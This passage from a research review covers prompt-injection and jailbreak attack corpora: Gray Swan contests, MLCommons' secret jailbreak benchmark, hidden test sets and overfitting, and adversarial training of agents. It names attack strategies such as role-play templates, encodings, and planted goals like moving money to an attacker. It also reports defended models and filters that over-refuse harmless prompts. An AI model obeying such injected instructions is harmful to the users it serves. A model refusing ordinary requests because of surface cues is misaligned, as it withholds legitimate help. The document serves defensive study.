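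Requesting an evaluation fills part of this gap. The researcher gets a score but cannot read the successful attacks, which they would need to find out why the defence failed. Outsiders also have to depend on Gray Swan, which sells security testing and monitoring. The company promised contestants in 2025 that it would not train its own defences on their attacks.

Private data is also harder to correct. *Gray Swan*, an online summary of how the company tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and fixed grading errors in ART. Outsiders had found similar faults in AgentDojo because they could inspect all of it. In Gray Swan's second contest, outsiders can inspect the judges but cannot check how the judges scored most of the successful attacks, or whether the 27 published strategies describe those attacks well.

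A language model labelled each attempt with about four strategies on average, and most strategies succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time. When an attack combines several strategies, the labels do not show which of them made it work. Some contestants also used the same strategy many times, and the organisers kept those repeats because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them.

Withholding the attacks still has a benefit. Anyone who obtained the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 when the contest ended could have used them against nearly every leading model and succeeded about half the time or better. A delayed release could limit what researchers lose, because the attacks become much less useful to criminals once companies replace the models. Gray Swan has announced no date for releasing the rest.

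### What system cards show about the use of the data

Companies report safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards show rapid improvement on Gray Swan's benchmarks. In spring 2025, ten ART attacks per scenario broke nearly every scenario on most models. By November, strong attacks beat Opus 4.5 within ten attempts only about a third of the time. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rival models, but after more attempts. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

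ART then became too easy to be of much use for Claude models. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported in August that Anthropic had replaced it with a benchmark of 1,130 widely effective attacks in 28 scenarios, developed with Gray Swan and the two institutes. The new benchmark covers the same three types of agent as the second contest and probably uses that contest's data. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5.

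These figures are consistent with Anthropic having trained its models on contest attacks but do not establish it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Contest attacks could be among the private datasets, but the description does not mention them.

Models can also improve without this data. In the transfer experiments, the benchmark attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Dziemian and colleagues do not name Google among the companies that worked with them, so most of this improvement probably came from something else. However, Google had sponsored the 2025 contest and may have used attacks from it.

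Other companies' documents contain even less evidence. In a comparison of safety documents from 2026, VentureBeat listed ART results only for Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, Google published no injection test for Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo. OpenAI and Meta were partners in the second contest, but their documents do not show whether it helped them.

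A falling success rate on contest attacks could also reflect overfitting to the corpus. Only fresh attacks can reveal this, as Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Gemini models showed. The newer models clearly resist the old attacks much better, but nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the contest data, which would show how much that data contributed.

### A few people supply most of the attacks

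The second contest had 464 participants, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, while the others averaged two or three. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this concentration to a small number of skilled people. Persistence may matter as much as skill, because if the same 50 people led all three counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but made far more attempts.

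Authorship of the most general attacks was even more concentrated. The organisers searched for groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios and found five. One person wrote the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups, and nine people wrote the fifth. If the author of the largest group had skipped the contest, the benchmark might have lacked its most widely effective template, and every model would have looked somewhat safer.

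The contest results are less precise than they appear. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for attacks on agents that use office and household tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is this narrow because every attempt is counted as separate evidence. If a few dozen people made most of the attempts and often reused their own texts, a second contest with different people could easily produce a rate well outside that interval.

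Reuse also affects how to interpret the steady growth in successes. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and Dziemian concluded that more effort always produced more breaks. But successes on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when contestants discovered templates that worked widely, and contestants could then add more by applying the same template to new scenarios. A fuzzer would have discarded most of those as repeats. Plotting the number of distinct techniques against the number of attempts would show whether contestants were still finding new weaknesses at the end.

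### The October 2026 contest

The third contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that new scenarios would appear weekly until 2 November. Searches in early December found no published results.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public site now always have their guardrails on. A low success rate in this contest may therefore be partly due to filters, which the organisers of the second contest had asked companies to remove. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with unguarded models, for vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

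Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the contestant has to understand the environment the agent works in, and the models have become harder to manipulate.

Attendance figures do not show how much the pool has shrunk. Participation fell from nearly 2,000 people in the first contest to 464 in the second, but the prize money also fell by about three quarters. Gray Swan's online chat community has grown from nearly 7,000 members in 2025 to about 15,000, but joining a chat server takes much less effort than breaking a model. Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep people engaged.

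Gray Swan is trying to train replacements. Its *Proving Ground* offers new practice challenges every Wednesday, and the relaunched site adds beginners' exercises and certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

Jobs are another incentive. The ten people with the most successes in the 2025 contest could get fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, and by the time of Croft's article Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen winners of its contests. The prospect of a job probably attracts serious contestants, but it may also draw the best of them into private testing, where even less of what they find becomes public.

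## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark: community attacks in a secret test set

MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and independent researchers that develops benchmarks, invites the public to contribute attacks and keeps the ones it chooses secret. Version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, sends single text prompts to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). The models have no tools and receive no second message, so the benchmark does not test agents, and its results are poor evidence of how well an email assistant resists a planted instruction. The release design is still relevant to agents, because MLCommons decided separately how much of the attacks, the judge and the results outsiders may see, and published its reasons.

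### How a technique becomes a test

In February, MLCommons (2026) asked outsiders to propose and implement well-documented jailbreak techniques. MLCommons applies the techniques to its own harmful requests, so a contributor gains nothing by submitting rewordings of one successful prompt. It assigns each technique to one of 17 mechanisms, which are grouped into eight categories in a public taxonomy.

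Version 1.0 uses twelve attacks, drawn from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. MLCommons does not invent any itself. Maple and colleagues don't say how many came from the community, so it is unclear how much the open call added.

The harmful requests, called seed prompts, come from the public practice set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The team ran about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. In each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crimes and privacy, it then shortlisted the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely. These prompts could produce harm, but most models handled them well, so an attack had safe responses to turn unsafe. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts per category, or 264 in all.

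Each model receives every seed prompt both unchanged and in versions rewritten by the attacks, with the same settings. A group of language models then scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and from 0 to 2 on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

### The resilience gap

The resilience gap is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share with one:

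resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

In MLCommons's example, a model responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. Comparing the two rates matters because some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2, and an attack should not be credited with those responses.

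Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap for text models was 19.8 points in the earlier version 0.5, but that version used different models, seed prompts, attacks and judges, so the difference does not show that models have become safer.

The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. Given the overall average, the other five must have averaged roughly zero.

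A small gap between the rates of unsafe responses with and without an attack can mean that a model was already unsafe. For requests about violent crimes, the rate rose from 1.56% without an attack (three of 192 responses) to 16.67% with one, a gap of 15 points. For suicide and self-harm, it rose only 2 points, from 14.06% to 16.05%, yet under attack the models were about equally unsafe in both categories. Anyone choosing a model needs the rate under attack as well as the gap.

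### Models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe responses less often under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations but cannot yet choose between them. A model may fail to understand a disguised request and reply with something harmless. The judge may fail to decode a disguised response and mark it safe. The model may also be robust, or it may have learned in training to refuse anything with the surface features of a jailbreak.

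Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates were only 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encode or slightly alter the text, or directly tell the model to ignore its rules, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. Encoded attacks may have done poorly because some models couldn't read them. This explanation is less convincing for the three models with negative gaps, because they are among the larger ones tested.

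Testers could check whether a model is refusing because of surface cues by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. If it refuses to give a pancake recipe when the request is in a familiar jailbreak template, it is reacting to the template. MLCommons says that in future work it may separate these refusals from refusals based on harmful content.

Maple and colleagues expect that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features would reduce useful capability only slightly. This is plausible for a chatbot, since ordinary requests rarely have those features, but less so for an agent that sorts reported phishing emails, because it routinely handles text that looks like an attack. Such refusals would also give little protection against techniques that look unfamiliar, and this benchmark cannot measure that weakness because it uses only known techniques.

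### What MLCommons withholds

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and broad categories | The techniques chosen, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Requests | The practice set that supplied the seed prompts | Which attack was applied to which seed prompt |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds |
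| Results | Each model's grade and resilience gap; averages by hazard and attack category | Each model's results by hazard and attack category; individual responses and scores |

MLCommons says it keeps the attacks secret mainly because developers could overfit to them and criminals could use them. It treats every release as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It hides the judge's components so that developers can't tune their models to it. It also keeps each model's results by hazard private, partly because it cannot yet calculate reliable margins of error for them.

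There is good evidence for the worry about overfitting. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open-weight model from Baidu, could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models tested.

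Misuse is a weaker reason to withhold this benchmark's attacks than to withhold Gray Swan's attacks on leading models, because many of the techniques are already in published papers. Publishing the set could still save an attacker some work, since the team had already tried each technique's documented variants on three models and kept the most successful.

The secrecy is also incomplete. A developer can train on published techniques from all 17 mechanisms and probably cover most of the twelve attacks without knowing which they are. Contributors know which techniques they submitted and may have told others. The maintainers of a community corpus can hide their selection and the exact prompts much more easily than the underlying ideas.

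Keeping prompts secret also limits which models MLCommons can test. MLCommons left out closed models partly because it cannot control what their providers retain, and partly because the providers' terms may forbid such attacks. Excluding closed models would seriously limit an agent corpus, since many widely used agents run on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes closed models even though its benchmark items are also private.

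### Trusting the keeper

Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report (2026) already relies on MLCommons' jailbreak tests, citing AILuminate results as evidence that models' defences weaken under deliberate attack. But a reader who doubts a score cannot rerun the test, and a developer whose model does badly cannot read the prompts that got past its defences.

The judge's error rates show why access matters. On 859 human-labelled responses, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, where the reported unsafe rate was 18.65%. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would have produced a rate of at least 37.9%, even if every response had been safe.

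The labelled responses may have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, but outsiders cannot check because MLCommons withholds both sets of responses. The labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and largely agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

MLCommons has been fairly candid about its mistakes. After running the tests, the team noticed that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B had helped generate the prompts for one attack, although the benchmark's rules excluded such models from testing. Maple and colleagues disclosed this and calculated that the overlap would not change the model's grade. An outsider without the attack code would have had little chance of finding it.

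Authorised auditors and researchers may inspect the full records under controlled conditions. These inspections have so far included a review of the attack code by an MLCommons member organisation. A review from outside the consortium would be more convincing, especially because some of the benchmark's contributors come from companies that build models. One contributor is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. There is no sign that this influenced the results, but an independent review would help settle whether it did.

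A keeper can also make some checks possible without revealing live attacks. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, keeps its scored items private but publishes others that its makers wrote and never used, so readers can see their form and difficulty. The keeper of an attack corpus could likewise publish unused attacks with harmless payloads. The keeper could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden set at the start and release the attacks once they are obsolete, so that anyone could verify that the set had not changed.

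### Measuring overfitting with a hidden set

MLCommons' hidden attacks cannot by themselves show whether a developer has overfitted to a public collection. Testing for overfitting also requires comparable public attacks, which version 1.0 does not have.

Suppose a corpus publishes 1,000 attacks and holds back another 1,000 of the same difficulty. A developer trains an agent on the public set. Afterwards, 3% of the public attacks succeed and 12% of the hidden ones do, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

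√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6.7 to 11.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The agent has learned something about the public attacks that does not carry over to the hidden ones. It may still have improved. If 30% of the hidden attacks succeeded before training, a fall to 12% is real progress, though much less than the public score suggests.

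Near-duplicates can make this calculation greatly understate the uncertainty. If each set has 50 techniques with 20 rewordings each, and all 20 succeed or fail together, each set contains only 50 independent results. The standard error rises to about 5.2 points, and a 9-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. The MLCommons benchmark has a similar limitation because it repeatedly transforms only 24 seed prompts per hazard.

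Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet. For b3, Bazinska and colleagues published much weaker attacks than the ones they withheld. A model that had never seen either set would do worse on the withheld one, and someone could easily mistake the difference for overfitting. Attacks collected later, against stronger models, cause the same problem.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but 33.8% accurate on the new ones. Young suggests that public test prompts may have entered the training data. The filter missed most of the new attacks, but the 57-point drop does not measure overfitting, because the two sets contained different kinds of prompts. Many of the new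 prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, while the public set included many harmless conversations.

The obvious remedy is to collect all the attacks first and split them at random, but this can put near-copies in both halves. Splitting by technique, or by contributor as the LLMail-Inject organisers recommended, keeps near-copies together but makes the halves harder to balance. If the attacks from Gray Swan's second contest had been split this way, the half with the most widely effective template would have been noticeably harder.

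Older models can help check whether the two halves are equally difficult. If a model released before the corpus existed has a 4-point gap between the halves, then about 4 points of the new agent's 9-point gap may come from a difference in difficulty. This correction is rough, because attacks that are hard for one model may be easy for another.

Another approach is to alter the public items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks resemble the originals much more closely than a new set would, though the changes may have made them harder. A corpus maintainer could similarly keep an attack's technique but change the planted goal or the document that contains it.

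### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A hidden set can lose its value even if nobody leaks an attack. Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a filter, all of which let through 12% of attacks in the long run, and tests each on a hidden set of 1,000 attacks. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will let through about 9.4%. A developer who picks that version will report an improvement that disappears on new attacks.

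If developers keep building on the versions that scored best, they gradually fit the hidden set without seeing it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites work by Blum and Hardt that demonstrated this effect, and gives ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, as a real case of the risk. By 2024, the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, reduces the problem by scoring entries on one part of its test data during a contest and on another part for the final result.

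A secret test set becomes less useful much faster when developers get detailed feedback. An overall score gives a developer one number, whereas a list of which attacks succeeded gives 1,000 separate results. To keep the set useful for longer, its keeper can report rounded scores, limit how often each developer may test, and replace attacks regularly.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list unlimited testing as a serious threat to how long a benchmark stays useful. They estimate that restricting on-demand testing, as AILuminate does, makes this failure 70% less likely. That figure is an expert judgement, and McGregor also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The paper also notes a drawback of this restriction, since a benchmark that researchers can download may help them improve models faster.

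MLCommons plans to offer its jailbreak tests as a service. This would let more developers check their models, but each extra score would make the hidden set less useful, so MLCommons would need to ration the tests or find new attacks faster.

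## Training agents on collected attacks

Developers cannot train on attacks that a benchmark's maintainers withhold, so withholding them has a drawback if training on collected attacks makes agents safer. Several recent experiments suggest that it does, sometimes by a large margin. They also suggest that a collection's size is a poor predictor of how useful it is for training.

### How adversarial training works

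MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, is a simple example of adversarial training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how its developers made each training example:

1. They took a request that came with some text, such as a document to summarise, and inserted an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of that text.
2. They recorded how the original model responded without the inserted instruction. This is the preferred response, *y*⁺.
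3. They recorded how the original model responded to the inserted instruction alone. This is the response to avoid, *y*⁻.

Training makes *y*⁺ more likely and *y*⁻ less likely when the model reads the altered text. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it does not lose its other abilities. Chen and colleagues noticed that, because the original model often obeys injected instructions, this penalty pulls the trained model back toward the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

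Their solution uses the clean version of each example. Let *x* be the clean input, *x*′ the same input with an injection, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that a model gives response *y* to input *x*. An ideal model would behave as if the injection were absent:

π_ideal(*y* | *x*′) = π_original(*y* | *x*).

Nobody has such a model, but the developer made *x*′ from *x* and can therefore compute the right-hand side for every training example. Training then minimises

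−log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / π_original(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / π_original(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ),

where π is the model in training, σ is the logistic function and β controls the penalty. MetaSecAlign's formula is the same except that it has *x*′ in place of *x* in the two denominators.

Chen and colleagues also replaced MetaSecAlign's fixed template with stronger attacks. For each training example, they had a language model write and revise up to 240 candidate attacks, then trained on the strongest. Training on these attacks reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with MetaSecAlign. The new formula reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

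With both changes, the open model Qwen3.6-27B fell to the search attack of Nasr and colleagues on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for MetaSecAlign, when the attacker had up to 800 attempts per task. The modified model performed about as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary ability. The search attack differs from the one used in training, but both use a language model that rewrites its earlier attempts, so a very different kind of attacker might do better.

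Generating attacks this way takes substantial resources, and Chen and colleagues have released theirs for others to train on. In their tests, training on the released set lowered attack success rates by factors of 2.5 to 22.5 without generating new attacks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a published collection can improve defences.

### How far the protection reaches

An attack can be new to a model in its wording, its technique, or the kind of task it appears in. Training seems to protect best against new wording.

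Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reported an early result in *Rapid Response*, which studied jailbreaks of chatbots that are now long out of date. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions it had not seen.

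When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. When they used a training set of the same size with the 1,000 reworded variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. So a developer may need only one example of a new technique to start building a defence.

However, the test included only recognisable variations of the original attacks, such as a different cipher or fictional setting, and no entirely new strategies. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to evade it, and that responding quickly helps little when a single failure could do serious damage.

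In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested protection against new techniques more directly. They built simulated tool environments automatically and planted injections using six strategies. Training a model on three of the strategies reduced the success rate of the other three from 37.19% to 26.92%. Training on all six reduced it to 25.45%, so the model got nearly nine tenths of the benefit without seeing those three strategies in training. But about a quarter of those attacks still worked in both cases.

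The same benchmark shows why the choice of attack strategies matters. Against GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, the least effective strategy succeeded 1.18% of the time and the most effective 59.14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to a different strategy, which succeeded 63.20% of the time. A collection that covered only the weakest strategy would have been almost useless for training either model.

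Protection can also disappear when the task changes. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign, on a set of coding tasks. Injections succeeded 82.0% of the time against the trained model and 83.0% against an undefended one. Datta and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but a gap of one percentage point is hard to interpret as meaningful protection.

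Datta and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies scored this kind of training. A common check counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's answer came at the start of the response, but the model often began with the user's task and carried out the planted instruction later. When they looked at the whole response, simple injections succeeded 38.0% of the time on a standard set of instructions.

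Large AI companies use adversarial training too. He and colleagues say that pairing it with automated red teaming is common practice, and they cite reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini, combining that training with other defences, and an adaptive test of Gemini 2.5.

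Indirect evidence suggests that such training matters. In Gray Swan's second contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance depended more on its family and training methods than on its general capability. Chen and colleagues report that their trained 27-billion-parameter model was as secure as GPT-5.5, which they estimate to be at least a hundred times larger. However, companies' models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training on attacks.

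### The larger collection that did not help

In the study that introduced PIPETTE, their system for generating attacks and training agents on them, He and colleagues tested whether more attacks make a better training set.

They began with two existing attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that learns to write injections by trial and error, earning a reward when one works. The researchers ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks involving shopping, software repositories and daily life. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

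The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the two collections. They tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that it had not seen in training. One was a static attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, and the other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. For each copy, they reported the success rate of the most successful attack.

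The best attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. Both copies were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises the tasks and earns a reward for finishing the user's job without obeying the attacker. The researchers also tried imitation, in which the agent learns to do what the original model did when there was no attack, and repeated the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

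The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the best attack succeeded. The last column shows the result of training on attacks from PIPETTE's own generator, described below.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
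| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

### How much 19 against 11 can prove

The headline comparison is 19 tasks against 11. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the 20-point gap would be

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. The data would then be compatible with a very large harm from using PISmith's collection or with no harm at all.

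Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so their results are not independent. This could make the evidence stronger or weaker, depending on how many of the 11 tasks were also among the 19, which the published totals do not reveal. If all 11 were, the larger collection did worse on eight tasks and better on none, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. If none were, it did worse on 19 tasks and better on 11, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time.

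The 40 tasks also resemble one another. They contain only 17 attacker goals, and all ten tasks in the team-messaging environment have the same goal. An agent that learned to resist that goal could improve its score by 25 percentage points.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the tasks are also unusually hard to defend. The researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, because testing all 420 available tasks with adaptive searches would have been expensive. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attackers would succeed across AgentDojo.

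The four other setups only weakly support the result. PISmith's collection did worse in three of them, but if the two collections were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, it would do worse in at least three about 31% of the time. Two of the three differences were also only one or two tasks.

The Llama results are a poor test of whether collection size matters, because PISmith produced 1,783 attacks on that model and RL-Hammer produced 1,671, a difference of 7%. Only the two Qwen setups compare collections of very different sizes. In those, the larger collection did worse by eight tasks with reinforcement learning and better by one with imitation.

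The study gives good reason to doubt that adding attacks reliably helps, since PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks on Qwen brought no clear benefit under either training method. It does not establish that a larger collection makes an agent less safe.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly rewordings. Once a generator has found a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by reusing it across tasks than by looking for another. PISmith and RL-Hammer both reward variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their generator earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

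To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted each description into a list of numbers, **x**, and looked for 32 basic techniques, the columns of a matrix **D**, such that every description was approximately a combination of a few of them:

**x** ≈ **D**γ, with most entries of γ equal to zero.

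This allows one attack to combine several techniques. Another language model then rates how fully the known techniques explain a new attack. Its score, *E*, ranges from 0 for an unfamiliar technique to 1 for one that the collection already covers.

A collection that keeps gaining new techniques should explain outside attacks better as it grows. The researchers checked this with the static attack from their tests. The average score for RL-Hammer's collection on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's collection kept growing but stopped improving after the first two of nine checks.

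PIPETTE's generator pays for new techniques directly. Besides the usual reward for success, each attack earns a bonus of

*s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that known techniques mostly explain, with *E* = 0.9, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks get nothing, so the generator cannot collect the bonus by writing nonsense. The system updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, which means that returning to an abandoned technique does not pay either.

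With this bonus, the average score on the outside attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. Training on the resulting collection also led to the fewest hijacked tasks in all four setups, as the table shows.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. A cleaner experiment would draw several training sets of equal size from one collection and vary only the number of techniques. He and colleagues acknowledge that low variety may not be the only cause of the gap, and that they have not compared the language model's ratings with human judgements.

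The result is compatible with the 2024 jailbreak study, in which more rewordings helped a great deal. Peng and colleagues tested the filter on relatives of the six strategies it had seen, and training on variants of a known technique is good preparation for that. The study by He and colleagues tested agents on attacks that the training collections explained poorly. A developer probably needs enough variants to cover each technique, and after that, new techniques more than further variants.

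The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested three models trained this way on the same 40 tasks, using the two adaptive searches. With the training, the stronger search's success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% of tasks against Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.0% to 5.0% against Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10.0% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The weaker search succeeded on 0% to 5.0% of tasks against the trained models.

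These are large improvements, but the attacker was fairly weak. A model with only four billion parameters wrote the attacks, without instructions tailored to PIPETTE. The training and test tasks were different, although they shared some general tools and had similar goals, such as transferring money to the attacker. PIPETTE also generates all its attacks against the untrained model, so it cannot find weaknesses that the training introduces.

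### Whether human collections repeat themselves

Machines wrote all of the attacks in this study. A single generator produced each collection, and its reward encouraged it to repeat whatever worked. A public contest has hundreds of authors with different ideas, so its attacks might be more varied.

But collections of human-written attacks, such as those from LLMail-Inject and Gray Swan's second contest, also contain many repeats. The incentive is much the same as for generators. If each success earns points, contestants will try a working text on every target where it might score.

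People may be better than trained attack generators at abandoning a technique that has stopped working, as a joint winner of Gray Swan's first contest eventually did when rewording failed. RL-Hammer's generator was under no comparable pressure to change technique, because its target stayed the same during training. Contest organisers can create that pressure by adding new models or defences, or by refusing to pay twice for the same technique.

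It is still unclear whether repetition in human collections weakens training in the way that He and colleagues propose. Their measure could help test this if researchers order a contest's attacks by submission time and check whether the later ones improve the collection's ability to explain attacks from another contest. If the score levels off after the first week, the organisers could spend the remaining prize money on a new scenario.

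### When training teaches the wrong cues

A model can also learn to resist attacks by relying on features unrelated to the attacker's intent. If every injection in a training set appears at the end of a document, the model can do well in training by treating any text there as an attack. It will then mishandle harmless text in the same position.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by giving models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, another defence that Nasr and colleagues broke, Llama 3 refused 90% of the second questions, up from 4%, but only 6% of the first. Its accuracy on the second questions fell from 62% to 5%.

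The effect varied with the model and the training method. After SecAlign training, Llama 3 refused 34% of the second questions and Mistral, another open model, refused 89.6%. MetaSecAlign reduced the risk by inserting attacks at random at the beginning or end of the text, but a model trained on those examples could still learn to treat the middle as safe.

Li and colleagues also looked at words that often occur in attacks. LakeraGuard, a commercial filter, blocked 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts that contained such words. The paper's summary reports an increase of up to 50%, but the two sets of prompts may also differ in other ways.

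A better test is to remove the words from the same prompts. This lowered LakeraGuard's rate from 58.5% to 47.7%, so the words accounted for only about 11 percentage points. The largest drop was 30 points, for a filter from Protect AI. Filters do react to individual words, but something else about these prompts also triggered them.

The evidence for a third cue, unfamiliar topics, is weaker. The trained models were less accurate on science and mathematics questions, which their training data did not cover. However, Li and colleagues did not compare these results with results on familiar topics, so the training may have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

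Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how often detectors block harmless text, a problem called over-blocking. Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Yet the same detector blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that mentioned subjects such as security or the instructions given to AI systems, and 48.1% of another 600 that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks.

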